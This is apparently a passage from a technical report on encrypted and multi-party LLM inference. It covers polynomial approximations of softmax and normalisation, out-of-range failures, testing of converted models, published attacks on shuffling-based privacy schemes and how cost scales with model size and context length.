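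### An exponential that explodes

The expression (1 + x/64)^64 approximates exp(x) with only six squarings. At x = −5 it gives 0.0055, while the true value is 0.0067. At x = −200 the expression in brackets is −2.125, and squaring it six times gives about 10²¹, while the true value is almost zero.

In softmax, the model should ignore a token with a score of −200, but this approximation would give that token practically all the attention. The approximation's output may also be too large for the ciphertext to hold, in which case it wraps around the modulus and the result is meaningless.

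The approximation is safe down to x = −128, where the bracket reaches −1. Each extra squaring doubles the safe range, but it also uses another level and doubles any existing relative error, so eight squarings multiply a small initial error by 256. Yu and colleagues report that the exponentials in NEXUS and MOAI, two earlier FHE systems, fail on the range of scores in Llama 3 8B.

Average error does not reveal this danger. A test on a million scores would show a low average error if none of them were below −128, but a single score below that could later ruin an answer. The permitted input range therefore matters more than the average error within it.

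### Softmax by repeated doubling

Fan and colleagues and *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* both use a safer method, which Cho and colleagues published in 2024. It relies on the fact that doubling all the scores is equivalent to squaring the softmax weights and dividing them by their new sum:

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σ softmax(x)ⱼ²

To compute softmax, the server first divides the scores by 2ᵏ, which narrows their range enough for a low-degree polynomial to approximate the exponential. It then normalises and squares the weights k times to undo the division. If two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their new weights after one round are the squares, 0.36 and 0.16, divided by their sum of 0.52, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. Normalising in every round stops the weights from growing as they would with repeated squaring alone.

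Ordinary softmax implementations subtract the largest score first, but finding it takes many comparisons. Fan and colleagues instead subtract a fixed upper bound, measured in advance for each layer. With 128 tokens, their formula for k allows the scores to spread over a range of about 19 in most layers, which need k = 2, and about 155 in the last, which needs k = 5.

The Llama 2 system in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* also uses k = 2, with an exponential of degree 15. The exponential takes four levels and each of the two rounds takes two, for a total of eight, compared with 13 in the original method. The server computes the normalising factors separately and bootstraps only those. There is only one factor per row of scores, so they fit in a few ciphertexts.

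### Division and inverse square roots

Normalisation requires an inverse square root. Newton's method starts from a guess y for 1/√a and repeatedly replaces it with

y(3 − ay²)/2

For a = 4, Newton's method for 1/√a should give 0.5. Starting from 0.6, it gives 0.468, 0.497 and 0.49997. Starting from 1, it gives −0.5 and stays there. Starting from 1.2, it diverges, giving −1.66, 6.6 and −565. The server cannot see a, so the designers need to know its range to choose a starting guess that always works.

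Goldschmidt's method is an alternative for division. To divide b by a, the server computes e = 1 − a and then the product

b(1 + e)(1 + e²)(1 + e⁴)…

For a = 0.8 and b = 1, the first three factors are 1.2, 1.04 and 1.0016, and their product is 1.249997, close to the exact answer of 1.25. The server can square e while it multiplies the earlier factors, so each new factor takes one level, whereas a Newton step for division takes two. The method works only if a is between 0 and 2, so the server must first scale a into that range.

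A polynomial can also replace either method. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* uses one of degree 128 for the inverse square root in softmax, because Newton's method takes less computation but more levels. To speed up the polynomial P, the server splits it into two of half the degree:

P(x) = U(x)² + V(x)² − m

The method evaluates U and V at the same time in slots that would otherwise be empty, squares both with one multiplication and adds the results. It can split U and V again in the same way. This loses about one bit of precision per level.

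### Piecewise functions and tables

MPC can compare numbers exactly, so it does not need one polynomial for the whole input range. In Zhu and colleagues' hybrid system, the server computes two polynomials for the middle part of GELU under CKKS. The parties then use MPC comparisons to select one of four values, which are the two polynomial results, zero and the input x. GELU is almost exactly zero for very negative inputs and almost exactly x for large ones, so an unusually large input does no harm at this step.

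Lookup tables can be equally robust if they have an entry for every possible input, as the masked tables in function secret sharing do. Proof systems use shorter tables. Wang's table for the exponential, for example, covers inputs from −8 to 8 in 65,536 steps. An input outside that range has no valid entry, so the prover cannot produce a proof without a rule for handling it. Under CKKS, the server would continue the computation without detecting the out-of-range input.

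Tables of this size are very accurate within their range. Wang measured a mean relative error of 0.026% for GELU and a change in perplexity below 0.0001. The errors also accumulated slowly across layers. In a 12-layer test model, replacing the functions in every layer produced less than three times the output error of replacing them in just one.

### Outliers in large models

Large language models make the range problem worse because a few of their internal values are hundreds of times larger than the rest. Some of these outliers come from attention sinks, tokens near the start of a text that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Others occur at particular positions in the vectors of almost every token.

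*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* deals with attention sinks by putting a few fixed tokens before the prompt. The extreme values then occur at those tokens instead of the user's. The fixed tokens are the same for every user, so the server can compute their keys and values once, without encryption.

The system handles outliers in particular positions by rotating the vectors geometrically, which is different from rotating the slots of a ciphertext. A suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but a smaller maximum. The developers apply the inverse rotation to the next weight matrix in advance, so the model's output stays the same and the server does no extra work.

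These are the largest values measured with and without the two remedies:

| Place in the model | Unmodified | With added tokens | With added tokens and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to normalisation | 2,244 | 7.65 | – |
| Input to SiLU | 23.0 | 10.8 | – |
| Input to softmax | 39.2 | 32.8 | – |
| Output of the feed-forward block | 310.6 | 12.1 | 1.92 |
| Output of the attention block | 10.1 | 9.9 | 1.08 |

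Smaller values also make bootstrapping more precise. The server has to scale the inputs to a bootstrap to between −1 and 1. Scaling down by a factor of 310 loses about eight bits of precision, while a factor of 1.92 loses about one. A value slightly above the expected maximum loses only a little more precision in a bootstrap but can cause a much larger error in a polynomial, so the developers use wider safety margins for polynomials.

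### Keeping the original functions

The mildest change is to approximate the original functions closely and leave the weights unchanged, apart from rotations that cancel out. Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that such approximations preserve high task accuracy in models from BERT-Tiny to Llama 3 8B. Yu and colleagues' approximated version of Llama 3 8B scores within 0.25 percentage points of the original and has the same perplexity per word, 8.83. Yu and colleagues do not say that these scores come from encrypted runs.

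Fan and colleagues added random errors to the outputs of Llama 3 8B's nonlinear functions and looked for the largest errors that would raise perplexity by no more than 0.001. For SiLU, the largest was 0.02, about 80 times the usual limit of 2⁻¹². This allowed them to reduce the average degree of SiLU's polynomial approximation from 64 to 23 and the time for the adjustable nonlinear steps from 0.49 to 0.23 seconds per layer.

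The actual polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79, an increase more than 100 times the limit in the random-error test. Polynomials with the strict limit of 2⁻¹² caused the same rise, so the cause is probably something both versions share, such as the input ranges or the inverse square roots in softmax. A less likely cause is that a polynomial's errors follow a fixed pattern, so they may add up where random errors cancel out.

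A rise of 1% is small, and the test used only 1,016 tokens and ran the polynomials without encryption. The paper has placeholders for the encrypted model's perplexity. Its only evidence for that model is one 128-token prompt, for which three encrypted runs all chose the expected next token. The accuracy figures in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* also come from a simulation. Belfort's count of changed tokens for Bel-0 is much stronger evidence that a close approximation can work at this size.

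### Substituting other functions and retraining

A larger change is to replace softmax or normalisation with a different function and train the model to work with it. MPCFormer, from 2022, replaced GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5 and the exponential in softmax with (x + c)², then trained the altered model to imitate the original. SecFormer kept the quadratic softmax but went back to an accurate GELU, because the quadratic GELU reduced accuracy too much.

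These substitutes also work properly only within a limited range of scores. With c = 5, a score of −15 gets the same weight as a score of 5, since (−15 + 5)² and (5 + 5)² are both 100. Training can teach a model to avoid such scores on familiar text but does not guarantee that they never occur.

*PowerSoftmax* describes a form of attention designed to train stably and to be easy to approximate with polynomials. A provider could build a new model around it, but would have to train and test that model instead of converting the one it already sells.

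Zhu and colleagues replace softmax with (x + c)⁵/R, where c and R are constants, so the resulting weights need not add up to one. They replace normalisation with a step that subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, which no longer shrinks unusually large vectors. They tested BERT-base on three standard tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), recognising paraphrases (MRPC) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

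| Task | Test examples | Original model | Retrained with substitutes | Retrained and encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 92.43% | 92.13% | 91.78% |
| MRPC | 408 | 87.75% | 87.01% | 86.76% |
| RTE | 277 | 72.56% | 69.43% | 70.03% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise the gap of 0.25 to 0.35 percentage points between the retrained model and the encrypted run on MRPC and SST-2. That gap measures only the effect of the cryptography. A customer would compare the encrypted run with the original model, against which it loses 0.65 to 2.53 points.

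The 0.25-point gap on MRPC amounts to one example, and the 2.53-point gap on RTE to seven. The encrypted run did slightly better than the retrained model on RTE, almost certainly by chance. These results rule out a very large loss of accuracy on the three tasks, but the tests are too small to measure losses of a point or less.

Guzelhan and colleagues report losses of 0 to 1.5% on the same three tasks for an encrypted BERT-Tiny with simplified softmax and normalisation. A model this small has few layers in which errors can build up, so the result is weak evidence of how a 32-layer model would perform.

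### Removing tokens or layers

Some systems save work by dropping part of the input. BOLT can optionally discard the half of the tokens that receive the least attention. This halves the work for the weight matrices in later layers and cuts the number of attention scores to a quarter. The parties must rank the tokens under MPC, because a visible ranking would reveal something about the prompt.

A sentiment classifier can often label a review correctly without half of its words. But when a model summarises a patient's record, the discarded tokens might include a dose or the word "not". Accuracy on classification tasks is therefore weak evidence that discarding tokens is safe when generating text.

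Removing layers reduces the work proportionally, so a model that keeps 24 of its 32 layers takes about three-quarters of the time to run. The result is a different model, so buyers should compare it with both the original and a smaller standard model that takes equally long to run.

### Long answers

Most published accuracy figures come from short classification tasks, where the model chooses once between two or three options. Small errors rarely change that choice. A model that writes text chooses from many thousands of tokens at every step, often between several that are almost equally likely, and each choice affects everything that follows.

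At Bel-0's rate of 0.028% changed tokens, about 87% of 500-token answers would be identical to the original model's. At a rate of 1%, fewer than 1% of answers would be identical. A different answer can be just as good, so measuring quality requires task scores rather than token comparisons.

Longer prompts can also push values out of range. In the doubling method, the first sum the server has to normalise can be anywhere from 1/n to n for a prompt of n tokens. That is 1/128 to 128 for a 128-token prompt and 1/4,096 to 4,096 for a 4,096-token medical record. Real prompts use only part of that range, and designers fit their polynomials to the part they observe, so measurements on short prompts may not hold for long ones.

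### Inputs outside the calibrated range

Designers usually set the ranges by running sample texts through the model and recording the largest and smallest values. Fan and colleagues widen each measured range by a factor of 1.2. They found similar ranges for two collections of general English text, WikiText-2 and C4, except in some layers. The ranges for medical records full of abbreviations and laboratory values could differ more.

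Kern and colleagues showed that ranges set from sample data can fail in small image classifiers. They set one network's ranges using a standard collection of handwritten digits, then tested it on digits from another collection. The network produced an out-of-range value on 5.18% of the new images when they were unaltered, and on 12.3% when the researchers searched for small rotations, shifts and noise that would cause one.

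For a larger network that classifies photographs, similar alterations pushed 46.7% of the images out of range, although the images still looked normal to a person. Kern and colleagues also ran a sample of the out-of-range digits under CKKS, and every one produced an arithmetic error. The server cannot detect these errors, and the user discovers them only after decrypting the answer.

A value that grows too large in one slot can corrupt the other slots in the same ciphertext, because overflow wraps the polynomial's coefficients around the modulus, and each coefficient depends on every slot. If a ciphertext holds inputs from several documents, an overflow in one could corrupt the answers for all of them.

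To prevent overflows, Kern and colleagues calculate ranges that no permitted input can exceed. This eliminated the overflows in their tests, but the guaranteed ranges are wider than sampled ones and need polynomials of higher degree. The photograph classifier's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.2% with degree 119, and to 75.1% with degree 247. The method has worked for networks of up to about 10,000 neurons, but Kern and colleagues expect the ranges to become too loose for much deeper ones. Large language models therefore still depend on sampled ranges and safety margins.

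### How to test a converted model

A useful test compares four versions of the model on the same inputs:

1. the original model
2. the model after any retraining, added tokens or removed layers
3. the same model with its polynomials or tables, run without encryption
4. the encrypted model

Each comparison between neighbouring versions isolates one source of error. The comparison between the first and the last shows what the customer loses.

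Token agreement is the most sensitive measure. Both models should receive the same preceding text at every position, because otherwise one early difference would make all the later tokens count as wrong. The sample also has to be large, because at Bel-0's rate of disagreement, a test with 1,016 tokens would most likely find no difference.

Perplexity also changes when the probabilities shift but the top choice stays the same. It is an average, so the report should also include the documents with the worst results. Task scores show whether the differences matter, and the tasks should resemble the intended use. The hospital should have clinicians compare full-length summaries from the original and encrypted models without knowing which is which.

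The range test needs the most inputs, because even 3,000 random prompts without an overflow show only that the true overflow rate is probably below one in 1,000. The third version can record how close each value comes to its limit on text from the customer's field, in every language the customer uses and at the longest permitted length. Testers should also search for inputs that exceed the limits, as Kern and colleagues did.

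Fan and colleagues' system would take nearly 13 days on one H100 to run those 3,000 prompts under encryption, even at 128 tokens each, so most of the testing has to use the unencrypted polynomial version. The encrypted runs should include a random sample and the prompts that came closest to the limits, where precision lost in bootstrapping is most likely to matter.

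## Shortcuts that weaken security

Approximation can also weaken security. The error in a CKKS result depends on the secret key, so a decrypted result can reveal the key to someone who should not have it. Some of the fastest systems show one party values that full encryption would hide.

### Why sharing a CKKS result can reveal the key

Decrypting a CKKS ciphertext (a, b) with the secret key s means computing b + a·s, which gives the message plus a small error. In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that anyone who has both the ciphertext and this exact result can work out the key.

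Suppose a ciphertext were just two numbers modulo 101, a = 17 and b = 58, and the client announced the decrypted result, 42. The result equals b + as, where s is the secret key, so 17s = 42 − 58 = −16, which is 85 modulo 101, and s = 5. In real ciphertexts, a and b are polynomials, so one result gives 65,536 equations for the 65,536 coefficients of s, which a computer can solve quickly.

The server in a chat service already has the ciphertexts, so the hospital must not give it the decrypted numbers. Text is much safer to share than scores, because choosing a token from the scores discards almost all of the error. The risk comes from features that send precise numbers back to the server, such as a bug report that includes the token scores.

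The remedy is to add random noise to any numbers before sharing them. Limiting an attacker's advantage in telling two possible errors apart to one in a million requires noise about 400,000 times as large as the difference between the errors. This noise removes about 19 bits of precision if the client shares a single number, and more if it shares many. To keep 12 accurate bits, the client would need a result accurate to about 31 bits, and higher precision uses up the modulus faster.

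Researchers disagree about whether the noise has to hide the worst-case error or only the typical error. In 2022 Li, Micciancio and two co-authors proved that noise based on the worst-case error is enough, and that much less is not enough in general. The worst-case error of a deep computation is far larger than the typical error, so some software based its noise on the typical error instead. In 2024 Qian Guo and colleagues recovered keys from such software by choosing computations in which the errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

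Andreea Alexandru and colleagues, including Micciancio, replied that developers set the noise for a particular computation and range of inputs, and that the attack went outside those limits. That answer works if everyone keeps to the agreed computation. In a chat service, the server runs the computation, so the client has to trust the server to run it as agreed.

### Cheap rounding in multi-party computation

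MPC protocols must drop extra digits after each multiplication. Suppose the parties want to drop the last digit of a secret 47. In preprocessing, they received shares of a random number, say 36, and of the same number without its last digit, 3. They reveal the sum of the secret and the random number, 83, drop its last digit to get 8, and subtract the shared 3 to get 5. If the random number had been 31, the sum would have been 78 and the result 7 − 3 = 4. The method rounds 47 up to 5 in seven cases out of ten and down to 4 in the other three.

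Neural networks tolerate this rounding error well, but the direction of rounding depends partly on a number the parties see. The result is rounded up exactly when the last digit of the secret is greater than the last digit of the revealed sum. Someone who saw a revealed sum of 83 and later learned that the value had been rounded up would know that the secret's last digit was above 3. Yun Li, Yufei Duan and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2023 and found it in many existing protocols. The usual security proofs assume a trusted party that rounds at random, independently of anything the parties see.

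Designers who keep the faster rounding method can argue that the rounded values stay secret-shared, so nobody learns whether each one was rounded up or down. The final answer mixes the effects of millions of roundings, and extracting one digit from it looks very hard. Designers can also prove security under a weaker definition that allows for this link. The leak is probably small in practice, but they should not claim the standard guarantee for a system that uses this method.

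Exact rounding requires a secret comparison after each product. This comparison adds several rounds of messages with ordinary secret sharing, or needs larger keys with function secret sharing.

### Shuffling activations instead of encrypting them

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier MPC studies in which nonlinear steps take 75 to 90% of the running time. If one party sees the activations unencrypted, it can compute any of these steps in two rounds, and the whole system becomes tens of times faster. Several systems shuffle the activations first to hide what they mean. *PermLLM* (2024) uses this approach for a model with 6 billion parameters and claims private inference within three seconds over a wide-area network.

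The designers mainly argued that there are too many possible orders to try, since even 100 values have about 10¹⁵⁷. *CENTAUR* (December 2024), which describes another shuffling system, stated that no existing work had broken shuffled transformer activations, but an attack followed about five months later.

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran et al., 2025) shows that an attacker with the model's weights can recover the prompt without undoing the shuffle. The attacker runs the model on every possible first token and keeps the one whose activations match. It then repeats this for each later token, building on the tokens already found. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a 50-token prompt, this takes at most 6.4 million trials instead of 128,000⁵⁰. If a language model suggests which tokens to try first, the search takes about 100 trials per token, or two minutes for the whole prompt.

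Shuffling the values within a vector hardly helps, because the attacker can sort both vectors before comparing them. Shuffling the order of the tokens doesn't help much either. One vector depends only on the first token, another only on the first two, and so on, so the attacker can recover the tokens in order.

The same group's *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) reports an attack on both shuffles combined. It recovered 97.6 to 98.9% of prompts perfectly from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 99.0 to 99.9% from Gemma 2 2B. Each test used 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, and a few longer prompts gave similar results.

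Two of the broken systems, STIP and Centaur, also had a statistical argument for their security, but it does not rule out recovering the input. Even if shuffled activations reveal less about the input than a single number computed from it would, a single precise number can be enough to tell 128,000 candidate tokens apart. These systems also hide the table of token vectors from the server, but Thomas and colleagues point out that many models reuse that table in their output layer, where the server has a shuffled copy of it.

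### Stealing the weights

Shuffling also fails to protect the provider's weights. In the attack by Li, Wang and colleagues, the client sends the same prompt many times. Each run shuffles the activations differently, but their values differ only by small random errors from fast rounding. The client matches each value to its nearest counterpart in the other runs, which puts all the runs in the same order. It can then solve for the weights with linear algebra. The recovered weights are also in a shuffled order, but the model works just as well.

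The attack took about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and 49,000 for GPT-2. At ordinary API prices, that many queries would cost less than a dollar, although protected queries would cost more. The stolen copy of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original, but at most six minutes of further training brought it down to 21.15. Both models are tiny, and the researchers say that accuracy falls as models grow, so the result does not show that a model with billions of parameters could be stolen this way.

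*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an attack on SAFHIRE, which evaluates the linear layers under FHE and returns shuffled results for the client to process. In the attack, the client sends an input of all zeros, then one input for each position, with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The answer to each of these later inputs reveals the weights attached to that position, in shuffled order. The attack recovered these weights without error for every linear layer of a small image classifier, using 5,712 queries. The recovered weights can be used to identify the model and make it easier to copy, but they are not enough by themselves to produce a working copy.

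SAFHIRE argues that encryption noise and shuffling together hide the model. But the client can decrypt correctly only if the noise is less than half the gap between neighbouring values, and rounding then removes the noise completely. Kim and Lee found that enough noise to stop the attack also ruined the model's answers.

### The defenders' replies

One response is to combine shuffling with other transformations, as KV-Cloak does for stored key-value caches. However, KV-Cloak reuses most of its secrets across requests. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) exploits this reuse with prompts that repeat a single token. In a block of 16 identical tokens, the 21 trillion possible orders produce only 16 distinguishable results, and comparing them reveals the reused secrets.

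The attacker must be able to read the stored caches, and its requests must be protected with the same secrets as the victim's. Under those conditions, Yi and colleagues tested 3,000 real prompts and recovered all the tokens in each complete block, but not their order. A language model put only 29% of the tokens in the correct position. Even without the order, the tokens were enough to pick the right password, card number or other private value out of 100 candidates 97.5% of the time. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw.

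Yi and colleagues propose encrypting the stored cache properly. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 103 to 555 milliseconds per prompt, compared with about 33 for KV-Cloak. The encryption protects the cache only in storage, because the server must decrypt it before using it.

ByteDance's AloePri is the strongest evidence that obfuscation can work at scale. The client secretly renumbers the vocabulary and transforms the weights with noise and secret matrices, then gives the altered model to the server. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. The altered model ran at about normal speed and lost 0 to 3.5% in accuracy, and the attacks tested recovered fewer than 5% of tokens.

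AloePri's extra steps are necessary because renumbering alone gives little protection. *DeepInvert* (2026) reports that an attacker can often identify the renumbered tokens by comparing their vectors with the public ones. Lin and colleagues also prove limits on the leakage, but their 5% figure describes only the attacks they tested, and even 5% of a medical record could include a name or a diagnosis.

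Thomas and colleagues propose a different replacement, Cascade, which divides the tokens among several parties so that none sees the whole sequence. They report that it resists their own attack and earlier ones. Cascade's security is statistical rather than cryptographic, and it depends on the parties not pooling what they see.

### Encrypting only part of the model or the prompt

In split inference, the client runs the first few layers and sends the activations to the server. This adds almost no overhead, but the server can reconstruct the prompt. *What Does the Server See?* (Mingyuan Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adjusts random token vectors until they produce the activations the server received, then replaces each vector with the nearest real token.

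One attack reconstructed messages between patients and doctors from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and more than 99.7% of the tokens it recovered were correct. The attack assumes that the server knows the weights of the client's layers, which is normal when the provider supplies the model. The paper describing the attack also proposes a defence, which adds noise in the directions that most disrupt reconstruction. This works better than ordinary random noise but has no cryptographic guarantee.

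Running more layers on the client before sending the activations does not reliably protect the prompt. Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.7% of prompts perfectly from unshuffled activations at layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B. The same problem affects any system that encrypts some layers and lets the server see the activations between them.

Encrypting only some tokens can be much safer. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* encrypts only the end of a Llama 2 prompt and keeps every value that depends on a private token encrypted. The private tokens have to come last because later tokens depend on all the earlier ones. This does not weaken the cryptography, but the user has to decide what is sensitive, and the public text may reveal the private part. If the public text describes a rare disease and its treatment, encrypting the patient's name may not hide who the patient is.

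### When a prover can predict the challenge

In the earlier sumcheck example, the prover falsely claimed a sum of 181, and the verifier's random challenge, 4, exposed the error. If the prover had known the challenge in advance, it could have sent the polynomial 82 + 13X + 4X². Its values at 0 and 1 add to 181, and its value at 4 is 198, which is what the verifier expects.

Sable derives each challenge by hashing the proof so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The transform should prevent this, because changing the polynomial also changes the hash. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov got around this protection in a standard proof system based on GKR, a widely used protocol built from sumcheck.

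The attack puts the hash function inside the program being proved, so the program can calculate the challenge and prepare values that fit it. For any program and any desired output, an attacker can build a second program that behaves identically, then produce an accepted proof that it gives that output, even when it doesn't. The attack works with any hash function. Earlier examples used protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

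Solberg uses GKR for Sable's table lookups, and Sable's security analysis treats the hash as a random function. The 2025 attack shows that this assumption can fail when an attacker chooses the program. But Sable fixes the model's architecture, and anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights, so the provider has little opportunity to hide a hash calculation. A provider with secret weights has more opportunity, although the 2025 attack used purpose-built circuits rather than transformers.

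Designers can respond by fixing the permitted programs in advance, limiting their depth, or choosing a hash too complex for those programs to compute. A slower hash for the challenges should add little to proving time, because a proof needs far fewer challenges than lookups. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev have also proposed a modified transform to defend against programs that compute the hash themselves.

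### What a sound system still reveals

Encrypted requests can still leak their sequence length, batch size, number of tokens and volume of communication, according to Das and colleagues. Under FHE, the server performs the same operations for all prompts of the same length, so the running time reveals a prompt's length but not its meaning.

Zhou and colleagues cite attacks on ordinary chat services that read encrypted answers from packet lengths and infer other customers' prompts from the timing of shared caches. FHE prevents the first attack if every token's ciphertext is the same size, but an observer can still count the tokens. Hiding the length of an answer requires always generating the maximum number of tokens. On Bel-0, that would increase the wait for a 20-token answer from about 16 seconds to nearly four minutes.

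A customer can also use the model's answers to train an imitation of it, with or without encryption. Providers normally look for suspicious patterns in the prompts, but under FHE they can't read the prompts, so they have to rely on limiting the number of requests.

### Adding a proof to an encrypted computation

To get both privacy and correctness from FHE, the hospital would need a proof that covers every key switch and bootstrap. In 2024 Louis Tremblay Thibault and Michael Walter proved a single TFHE bootstrap in about 20 minutes on a large cloud server. That is roughly 100,000 times as long as the bootstrap itself, which takes on the order of ten milliseconds.

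Newer provers are much faster, but none of the timings for Sable or FlashProve cover encrypted computation. For an unencrypted model, Sable's proof takes 50 times as long as the inference. At that ratio, proving the CKKS inference for a 100-token answer from Bel-0 would take nearly an hour on the same hardware, and at the ratio for the TFHE proof it would take more than two months. The estimate based on Sable is optimistic, because CKKS arithmetic uses many different primes and does not fit Sable's design.

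Random tests take less computation. With an open-weight model, the hospital can mix in prompts whose answers it already knows, and the server can't tell which prompts are tests. About 300 tests would give a 95% chance of catching a server that cheats on 1% of requests. The hospital should not complain immediately after each wrong answer, though, because a malicious server could alter ciphertexts and use the complaints to learn about the data or the key.

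### What the security rests on

| Method | Main assumption | What an attacker could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| CKKS and TFHE | Certain lattice problems are hard | Read prompts and answers, including old recordings |
| Three-party secret sharing | No two parties collude | Combine the shares and read the data |
| Function secret sharing | The servers and dealer don't collude, and a cipher such as AES produces random-looking output | Recover masked values |
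| zkLLM | Certain elliptic-curve problems are hard | Prove false statements |
| Sable and FlashProve | Hash functions resist collisions and behave like random functions | Prove false statements |

The lattice problem behind CKKS is to find the secret key from many equations, each with a small error. Many systems speed up bootstrapping by using secret keys in which most coefficients are zero, which makes the problem slightly easier to solve. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* uses such keys and chooses its other parameters to keep 128-bit security. FHE also needs evaluation keys that contain encrypted information about the secret key, and designers assume that publishing them is safe.

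A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, but researchers know of no efficient quantum attack on the lattice problems or hash functions used here. A proof only has to be sound when someone relies on it, but a medical record may need to stay secret for decades. An attacker can store the record's ciphertext until a better attack appears.

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December 2026, they named no algorithms, so their announcement does not show whether any of these assumptions is in doubt.

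## How cost grows with model size, context length and number of users

Most of the encrypted runs described so far used models of up to 8 billion parameters and prompts of up to 128 tokens. The cost rises at different rates with larger models, longer prompts (such as a full medical record) and more users.

### Counting the work

Suppose a model has L layers, vectors of width d and H attention heads, and the prompt has n tokens. Apart from constant factors, the main steps grow like this:

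- multiplications by weights: L × n × d²
- multiplications in attention: L × n² × d
- activation functions and normalisation: L × n × d
- exponentials in softmax: L × H × n²

For a prompt of fixed length, the published dimensions of BERT-base and the Llama 3 models give these increases:

| Work | BERT-base to Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B to 70B | Llama 3 8B to 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 82 times | 9.8 times | 58 times |
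| Numbers entering the layers | 14 times | 5.0 times | 16 times |
| Activation functions | 12 times | 5.0 times | 15 times |
| Exponentials | 7.1 times | 5.0 times | 16 times |
| Layers in sequence | 2.7 times | 2.5 times | 3.9 times |

The number of bootstraps under FHE, the amount of traffic under MPC and the number of table lookups in proofs mostly grow as shown in the three middle rows. The number of rounds under MPC grows as shown in the last row and hardly depends on width. If depth and width increase in proportion, the number of parameters grows as d³ but the number of nonlinear steps grows only as d², so a model with ten times as many parameters has about 4.6 times as many nonlinear steps.

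Under cryptography, long prompts also start to slow inference at much shorter lengths, because nonlinear functions are slow relative to multiplications. In ordinary inference with Llama 3 8B, attention needs as many multiplications as the weight matrices only when a token has about 26,600 tokens of context. The exponentials in softmax outnumber the SiLU evaluations once the context exceeds 448 tokens.

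### BERT-base and Llama 3 8B on one GPU

Compiled with TurboFHE (You et al.), BERT-base ran in 15.0 seconds and Llama 3 8B prefill in 94.5 seconds on a single H100, both with 128 encrypted tokens. Llama has about 73 times as many parameters but took only 6.3 times as long.

Part of the reason for this is that Llama fills its ciphertexts' slots more fully. A BERT-base input has 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers, which would fit in three ciphertexts, but THOR's program, which the BERT run used, spreads them over four. Llama's 524,288 numbers fill 16 ciphertexts exactly. The number of ciphertexts per layer therefore grows only fourfold, while the width grows 5.3-fold. With 2.7 times as many layers, Llama should take about 10.7 times as long.

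The rest of the difference probably comes from the algorithms, because the Llama run used Sylph's method instead of THOR's. With the same compiler and GPU, Cerium's Llama program would take about 340 seconds, 23 times as long as BERT. When Cerium's programs for the two models run with Cerium's software on an A100, their running times differ by a factor of 8.8. The choice of programs can thus change the ratio of Llama's running time to BERT's from 6 to 23.

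Going from 8B to 70B parameters increases the number of values entering the layers fivefold and the number of multiplications by weights almost tenfold, which would put a 70B model at 8 to 15 minutes. Fitting a curve to the two H100 times gives only about four minutes, with time growing as the 0.43 power of the parameter count. That is almost certainly too low, partly because Llama 3 8B already has the saving from fuller slots, so a larger model would not gain it again.

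Memory grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Jayashankar and colleagues estimated 1.5 TB for BERT-base and 112 TB for Llama 3 8B, so a 70B model would need nearly 1,000 TB. Cerium's hundredfold compression would reduce that to about 10 TB, still several times the combined memory of eight B200s. Copying 10 TB to eight GPUs over standard connections would take about 20 seconds for every pass through the model.

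### Longer prompts under encryption

Packing many values into each ciphertext makes cost grow in steps, rather than smoothly, as the prompt gets longer. In Cachemir's layout for decode, the attention scores for 1,024 tokens fill one ciphertext, so token 1,025 needs a second ciphertext and more bootstrapping. In the column layout of Zhang and colleagues, a longer prompt can fill otherwise empty slots without adding operations for the weight matrices.

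Once the slots are full, attention scores become the main problem. The scores in one Llama 3 8B layer fill 16 ciphertexts for a 128-token prompt and would fill 16,384 for a 4,096-token record. THOR's program bootstraps every ciphertext of scores. At the 18.8 milliseconds per bootstrap that You et al. measured on an H100, doing this once in each of Llama's 32 layers would take 10 seconds for the prompt and 2.7 hours for the record. Llama doesn't use the scores between a token and those after it, and skipping them would halve the time.

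Sylph's method bootstraps only the normalising factors in softmax, which avoids most of this work, but the server must still evaluate all the exponentials. Leaving most of the prompt public helps more, because the attention computation then grows with the private length times the total length. The hospital can't do this because its whole record is private.

The encrypted key-value cache grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of tokens. At Cachemir's rate of 17 GB per 1,024 tokens, a 4,096-token record would need 68 GB, most of the memory on an 80 GB A100. Follow-up questions also lengthen the context because, as Belfort explains, each new request has to include the encrypted history.

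### Longer prompts in a proof

Sable's three timings for Qwen2.5-32B show how proofs grow with length. One sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, four such sequences take 253, and one sequence of 16,384 takes 398. The last two cover the same number of tokens, so the difference between them is due to attention. The times fit this formula, in which each length is in units of 4,096 tokens:

seconds ≈ 39 + 41.5 × (total length) + 12 × (sum of the squared lengths of the sequences)

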